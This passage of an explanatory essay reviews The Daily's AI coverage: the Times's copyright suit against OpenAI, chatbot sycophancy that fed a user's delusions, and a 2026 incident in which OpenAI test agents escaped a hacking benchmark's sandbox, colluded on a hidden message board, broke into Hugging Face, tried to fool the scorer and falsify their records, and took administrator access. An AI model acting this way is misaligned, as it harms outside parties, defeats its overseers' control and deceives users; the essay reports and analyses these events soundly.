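None of these rulings binds the New York court hearing the Times's case. That court must follow the Second Circuit, which in 2015 allowed Google to copy whole books, make them searchable and show short snippets. The appeals judges accepted that a snippet might supply a historical fact and cost the author a sale, but held that copyright does not generally protect against that kind of loss. OpenAI's case depends heavily on this precedent. The publishers' best reply is that Google's search helped people find books, while a chatbot can make it unnecessary to visit a publisher's site. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quote Microsoft's lead lawyer, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of supplying links.

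### The lawsuit in late 2026

IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported that Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims in April 2025 but let the central ones proceed. The case now includes four other groups of news publishers. On 4 September 2026 all the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on questions where the important facts are undisputed.

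OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that ChatGPT almost never reproduces the plaintiffs' articles. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million user conversations and found 24 verbatim copies of the plaintiffs' work, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. When those experts tried to force copying, using over 250 million prompts and special access to the models, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. The brief adds that over 95% of the Times articles at issue are older than OpenAI and that two-thirds appeared before 1981. These figures make it hard to argue that people use ChatGPT as a free archive of the Times, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI needed permission to copy the archive.

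PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes some of the publishers' evidence on that question in its account of the briefs. OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007 under a licence that allowed only non-commercial work in linguistic education, research and technology development. The Daily's episode had similarly described companies disregarding YouTube's rules.

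The publicly available evidence on financial harm favours OpenAI. An economist it hired found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the plaintiffs' sites less, and the Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025. Most of the publishers' figures are redacted in the public version of their brief. The publishers argue that the defendants must prove there was no harm, including to markets that might develop. One such market, for AI training licences, already exists, since OpenAI has made agreements with more than twenty publications. But both California judges refused to count lost licence fees as harm, because authors are entitled to those fees only if training requires a licence.

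How the court counts infringed works when setting damages could matter as much as fair use. The law sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work, and the publishers want every article to count as a work. The Times alone lists 6,030,928 articles, so it would be owed at least $4.5 billion if it won on all of them. If each day's paper counted as one work instead, the minimum for its roughly 35,000 issues from 1928 to 2024 would be about $26 million.

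The suit also covers ChatGPT's web browsing, which fetches current pages to answer questions. Times employees were discussing the browsing program by 1 April 2023, and OpenAI argues that the Times consented to it by leaving it unblocked for almost a year. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in October that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If the court accepted that distinction, the Times would win a partial victory, on the part of ChatGPT closest to its daily business.

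Each side has accused the other of misconduct over evidence. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, and the Times's lead lawyer said OpenAI had lied to the court about its ability to search its own data, The New York Times (2026) reported. In October the publishers withdrew a study after OpenAI complained that the publishers' lawyers had funded it without saying so.

The US government sided with OpenAI in September, telling the court that a mistaken ruling on fair use would obstruct scientific progress and damage American prosperity (United States, 2026). Judge Stein had not ruled by early November. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), Axios expected a decision within months and said a trial was possible in 2027.

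### A newspaper reporting on its opponent

In the April 2024 episode, Barbaro told listeners that the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft and that the newsroom was separate from the suit. He was right to disclose this, and it lets listeners discount what they hear, but it only partly resolves the conflict of interest. The separation keeps the company's lawyers from directing the coverage, but the journalists still work for a business that could gain billions of dollars from the suit, and they wrote some of the articles in dispute. The title "A.I.'s Original Sin" was also hardly neutral while a court was considering whether anyone had done wrong.

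The reporting is somewhat reassuring because its main findings, about YouTube videos and Meta's plans for books, did little to prove the Times's own claims. The findings were also as embarrassing for Google and Meta, which the Times had not sued, as for OpenAI.

The Times had a conflict of interest in covering OpenAI even before it sued the company. The two were negotiating for much of 2023, so the Times already had a commercial interest in OpenAI when The Daily covered the company's board crisis in November.

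Since then, the paper's written stories about OpenAI have usually included a sentence or two in parentheses about the suit and the companies' denial. OpenAI complains that the Times puts these in the middle of stories to advertise its legal claims. That complaint is weak, because many readers would never reach a notice at the end. OpenAI also says the paper barely covered the California rulings in June 2025. If so, that is more serious, because readers can't learn from a disclosure what the paper left out. Nobody seems to have counted how often later episodes of The Daily on AI repeated Barbaro's disclosure.

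Nearly all large news publishers have a stake in the matter. The Times uses OpenAI's models internally and licenses its journalism to another AI company. The Associated Press, The Atlantic, Axios, News Corp and Vox Media have agreements with OpenAI. Axios disclosed its agreement at the end of its article on the lawsuit.

### Two forecasts about data

The Daily warned in the episode that AI companies might run out of usable data by 2026. The date came from Epoch AI, a research group. Two months after the broadcast, Epoch revised its forecast and estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data".

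Good text did become scarce enough for companies to pay for it, but AI models kept improving in 2026, contrary to one reading of the forecast. The government's brief in the Times case cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which no model could have done when the episode came out.

Companies got around the shortage partly with synthetic data, text that models produce for training other models. Metz had said this might not work, because models make mistakes and could be trained on their own errors. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues confirmed the danger in Nature that July by training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare information disappeared first, and the later models wrote nonsense. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data could prevent this collapse.

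Checking the output helps even more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model write hundreds of thousands of worked solutions and other answers, discarded the wrong solutions, and used the rest to train smaller models, which became much better at mathematics. The method is most reliable where a program can verify an answer, as in mathematics and coding. Metz's doubt was reasonable in April 2024 but has proved mistaken for those subjects. It holds up better for news, because someone still has to find out who won yesterday's election, however many plausible reports a model can invent.

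## Chatbot attachment, work and rogue agents, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 The Daily turned from how companies build chatbots to what can happen to people who talk to them for hours a day. Kashmir Hill was the guest on the two main episodes.

### Ayrin and Leo

The Daily's *She Fell in Love With ChatGPT. Like, Actual Love. With Sex* (2025) came out on 25 February. It followed a January article in which Hill (2025) described Ayrin, a 28-year-old with a busy social life and an AI boyfriend. In the summer of 2024, Ayrin saw an Instagram video of a woman asking ChatGPT to play a neglectful boyfriend. Another of the woman's videos explained how to make the chatbot flirtatious. Ayrin wrote her own instructions and named the chatbot Leo. She was married but living in a different country from her husband while she trained as a nurse.

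Leo's affection is easier to explain than Sydney's, because Ayrin had asked for a boyfriend and specified what kind. Leo answered at any hour and had no needs of its own, but after roughly 30,000 words it lost the earlier parts of the conversation, and Ayrin had to start a new Leo and coach it again. OpenAI's rules at the time barred erotic material, but she found ways around them. The company told Hill that it was paying attention to such relationships as it decided how ChatGPT should behave.

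The relationship faded soon after the broadcast. By the end of March, Ayrin was barely using ChatGPT but still paying $200 a month for it, according to a follow-up article by Hill quoted in FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025). She had developed feelings for a man who also had an AI partner, and she asked her husband for a divorce. Meanwhile, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to improve engagement, which made its replies overly agreeable, so Ayrin found its advice hard to trust.

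### "Trapped in a ChatGPT Spiral"

That agreeableness did far more damage in Hill's second episode, "Trapped in a ChatGPT Spiral", which The Daily released on 16 September 2025. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a simple question about pi. He added some thoughts about mathematics, and the chatbot praised them. It soon told him that he had founded a new field of mathematics, and later that his discovery could break the encryption protecting the internet. Brooks spent about 300 hours on the conversation over three weeks and tried to warn the authorities. He asked for a reality check more than fifty times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He finally put the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which said the chance that it was true was close to zero.

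Training is part of the cause, because companies tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The other part is the length of the conversation, since flattery builds on itself as Sydney's dark replies did. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, read some of the transcript for the Times and compared chatbots to improvisers, as McGregor had done. Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman also gave Gemini parts of Brooks's conversation, and it then played along much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had probably been sceptical earlier because it was given the theory without the three weeks of enthusiastic conversation. Asking the same chatbot in the same conversation was therefore a poor check.

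The episode also told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls at the end of September. In court it denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than a hundred times. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation that prompted the recommendation.

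Hill's cases cannot show how common such spirals are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people, though the estimate does not show how many were already ill or how many the chatbot made worse.

Newer models reinforce delusions much less often. Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer reported in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that the evaluation lab Transluce had tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for most of Brooks's and Raine's conversations, encouraged delusions in 82% of chats. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, did so in about 6%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 in 36%. Language models played the users, so the percentages may not hold for real people, but the method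 is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Platformer partly credits lawsuits for the improvement.

### DeepSeek, programmers and open models

Three episodes in the same period dealt with the industry and its workers. "China Challenges Silicon Valley for A.I. Dominance", from early 2025, was about DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. They were reacting partly to DeepSeek's report that it had trained R1's base model for less than $6 million. That sum covered the computing for the final training run but not salaries, earlier experiments or the price of the chips.

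The Daily's *The Workers Letting A.I. Do Their Jobs* (14 April 2026) drew on the journalist Clive Thompson's interviews with about 75 software developers at large technology companies, small businesses and start-ups. Many had handed so much work to AI that they barely programmed any more. Programming suits AI agents because an agent can run its code, read the error messages and try again. The interviews are good evidence of how early adopters' work had changed, but weaker evidence of how much faster they had become. In an early 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

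The 31 July 2026 episode was about open models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. DeepSeek's are among the best known. Researchers can examine open models freely, and users don't have to depend on a few companies. But the maker cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. Newton pointed out in a column that summer that if criminals use a closed model in a cyberattack, its owner can suspend their accounts or report them to the police, and nobody can do that with an open one. The issue had become urgent ten days before the episode, when OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked another company.

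### The agents that left a test

The Daily devoted its 3 September 2026 episode, "A.I. Is Outsmarting Its Creators", to that attack, with Kevin Roose as the guest. Because the Times was still suing OpenAI, the company's own account is a useful check on the story. OpenAI admits most of the damaging facts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published eight days before the episode.

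OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent was to work alone, on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

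The isolation failed well before the attack. During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, and some used it to reach the internet. By 4 July they had crashed the service by overloading it. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

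METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written for Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they posted about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

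Investigators found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to get the answer to any ExploitGym task. But some had read in the paper describing the test that a scorer would also check whether an agent had found its answer in the intended way. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it, rather than trying to steal the answers, which early reports had given as the motive. Others tried to falsify the records of what they had done. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents found their answers, so although the agents got past the company's containment, their days of hacking did not raise their scores.

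### The alignment argument

Roose treated the attack as an alignment problem, and OpenAI's findings support him. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that produces most of an agent's skill, developers reward a model when it completes a task. The reward also strengthens whatever the model did along the way, including any cheating that the grader missed. The agents therefore need not have had a grudge against Hugging Face or a wish to be free. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and network settings had become more frequent during a training run for the research model, and that the training had reinforced them. It also found a rise in unauthorised messages between agents.

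The difficulty of the tasks made the problem worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that has learned to keep going, but never that it may stop, will try riskier methods as the permitted ones run out. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Other agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles the subgoal of gaining control that Hinton described in 2023.

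Some agents refused to take part, including one that wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical." A few interfered with the transfer of private data. So the models had learned something about limits, but too unevenly to restrain a group of hundreds. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did.

By September Roose was less optimistic, and his earlier writing helps explain why. In 2023 he had reassured readers that Bing could write about hacking but could not do it. Three years later that reassurance no longer held, and the people building the systems also sounded less confident. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model in one of its hacking tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. PBS's *Artificial intelligence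 agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reported similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

People disagree much more about how close the attack came to a real loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that agents might soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and draw later, more capable models into it. Her percentage is a sign of alarm rather than a measurement, since nobody knows how much further agents would have to go. But the evidence does have a real gap, because the investigation covered events only up to 13 July. The agents gained administrator access at OpenAI between then and 19 July, and the only account of that period is a brief one from the company. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence does not rule out agents having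 set up a lasting presence at OpenAI, though he doubted that they had.

The three investigators had six days to study thousands of pages of transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

### Was "rogue" the right word?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave a very different account in a television interview on the day of the episode. Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the incident a story about the company "sidelining very basic engineering practices", according to the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. In her view, talk of rogue machines wrongly attributes intent to the models, and it benefits OpenAI by shifting blame to the software and advertising its power.

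Others reached similar conclusions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gave the view of security specialists. In *Agents Find a Way* (2026), Dan Shipper, the head of the media company Every, said that OpenAI had taken a model trained to be unusually persistent and run it without its safeguards against hacking, and that the rogue-agent angle missed this.

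OpenAI's account supports much of this. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how much that mattered. Axios put the missed warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but was not running it on these tests. The company says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Later experiments showed that the instructions and surrounding software in ordinary ChatGPT can make such attacks over a hundred times less likely.

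Newton replied to the early sceptics in his column on what he called "AI denialism". He wrote that their arguments "serve as invitations to stop thinking about AI". That is too harsh on Khlaaf, who was asking people to think about AI companies. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, as he discloses at the top of his columns.)

A better reply is that bad management explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, though OpenAI's training had taught them to push against barriers. Khlaaf's claim that basic practice could have "perfectly prevented" the attack is also hard to sustain, because some of the flaws the agents used were unknown beforehand. Better monitoring would very probably have cut the attack short, and that is still a strong criticism.

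The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they acted outside what the operator had authorised, but the word misleads if it suggests private ambition, since nearly everything they did began with trying to pass a test. Khlaaf is right that the word can blur responsibility, though OpenAI did not use it to claim innocence. The company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", delayed its largest planned training run and began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. It also called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, which presents the lesson as one for the whole industry even though the tests were OpenAI's own.

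The argument over the word affects what governments should do. Security rules and penalties might be enough if the fault lay only in OpenAI's procedures, but if companies cannot yet train capable agents to stay within their instructions, there is a case for slowing down until they can. In July, nearly 1,400 technology workers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Some investors dismissed the idea as an attempt by the leading companies to shut out competitors. Those companies would benefit from rules that preserved their lead, but their interest in a slowdown does not make the agents any safer.

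### Roose leaves the Times

The September episode came at the end of Roose's time at the paper. In *Leaving The Times*, Roose announced in June that he and Newton would finish Hard Fork in August and start their own company. He did not cite a quarrel with the Times as a reason, and wrote that he and Newton wanted to own what they made. By 16 September, NPR (2026) was calling him "formerly of *The New York Times*". The Daily therefore lost the guest who had explained ChatGPT, Sydney and the Hugging Face attack to its listeners.

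In October, Roose and Newton launched a new podcast, Machine Gods, with NPR, and Roose published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book about the race to build superhuman AI. They call their approach "AI realism", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). They promised to take seriously what AI companies' employees say about catastrophic risk, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. But they said they had "always resisted being doomer journalists", because coverage that leaves people no response but panic can make them feel hopeless. In their second episode, they gave two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired the chance to tell their side.
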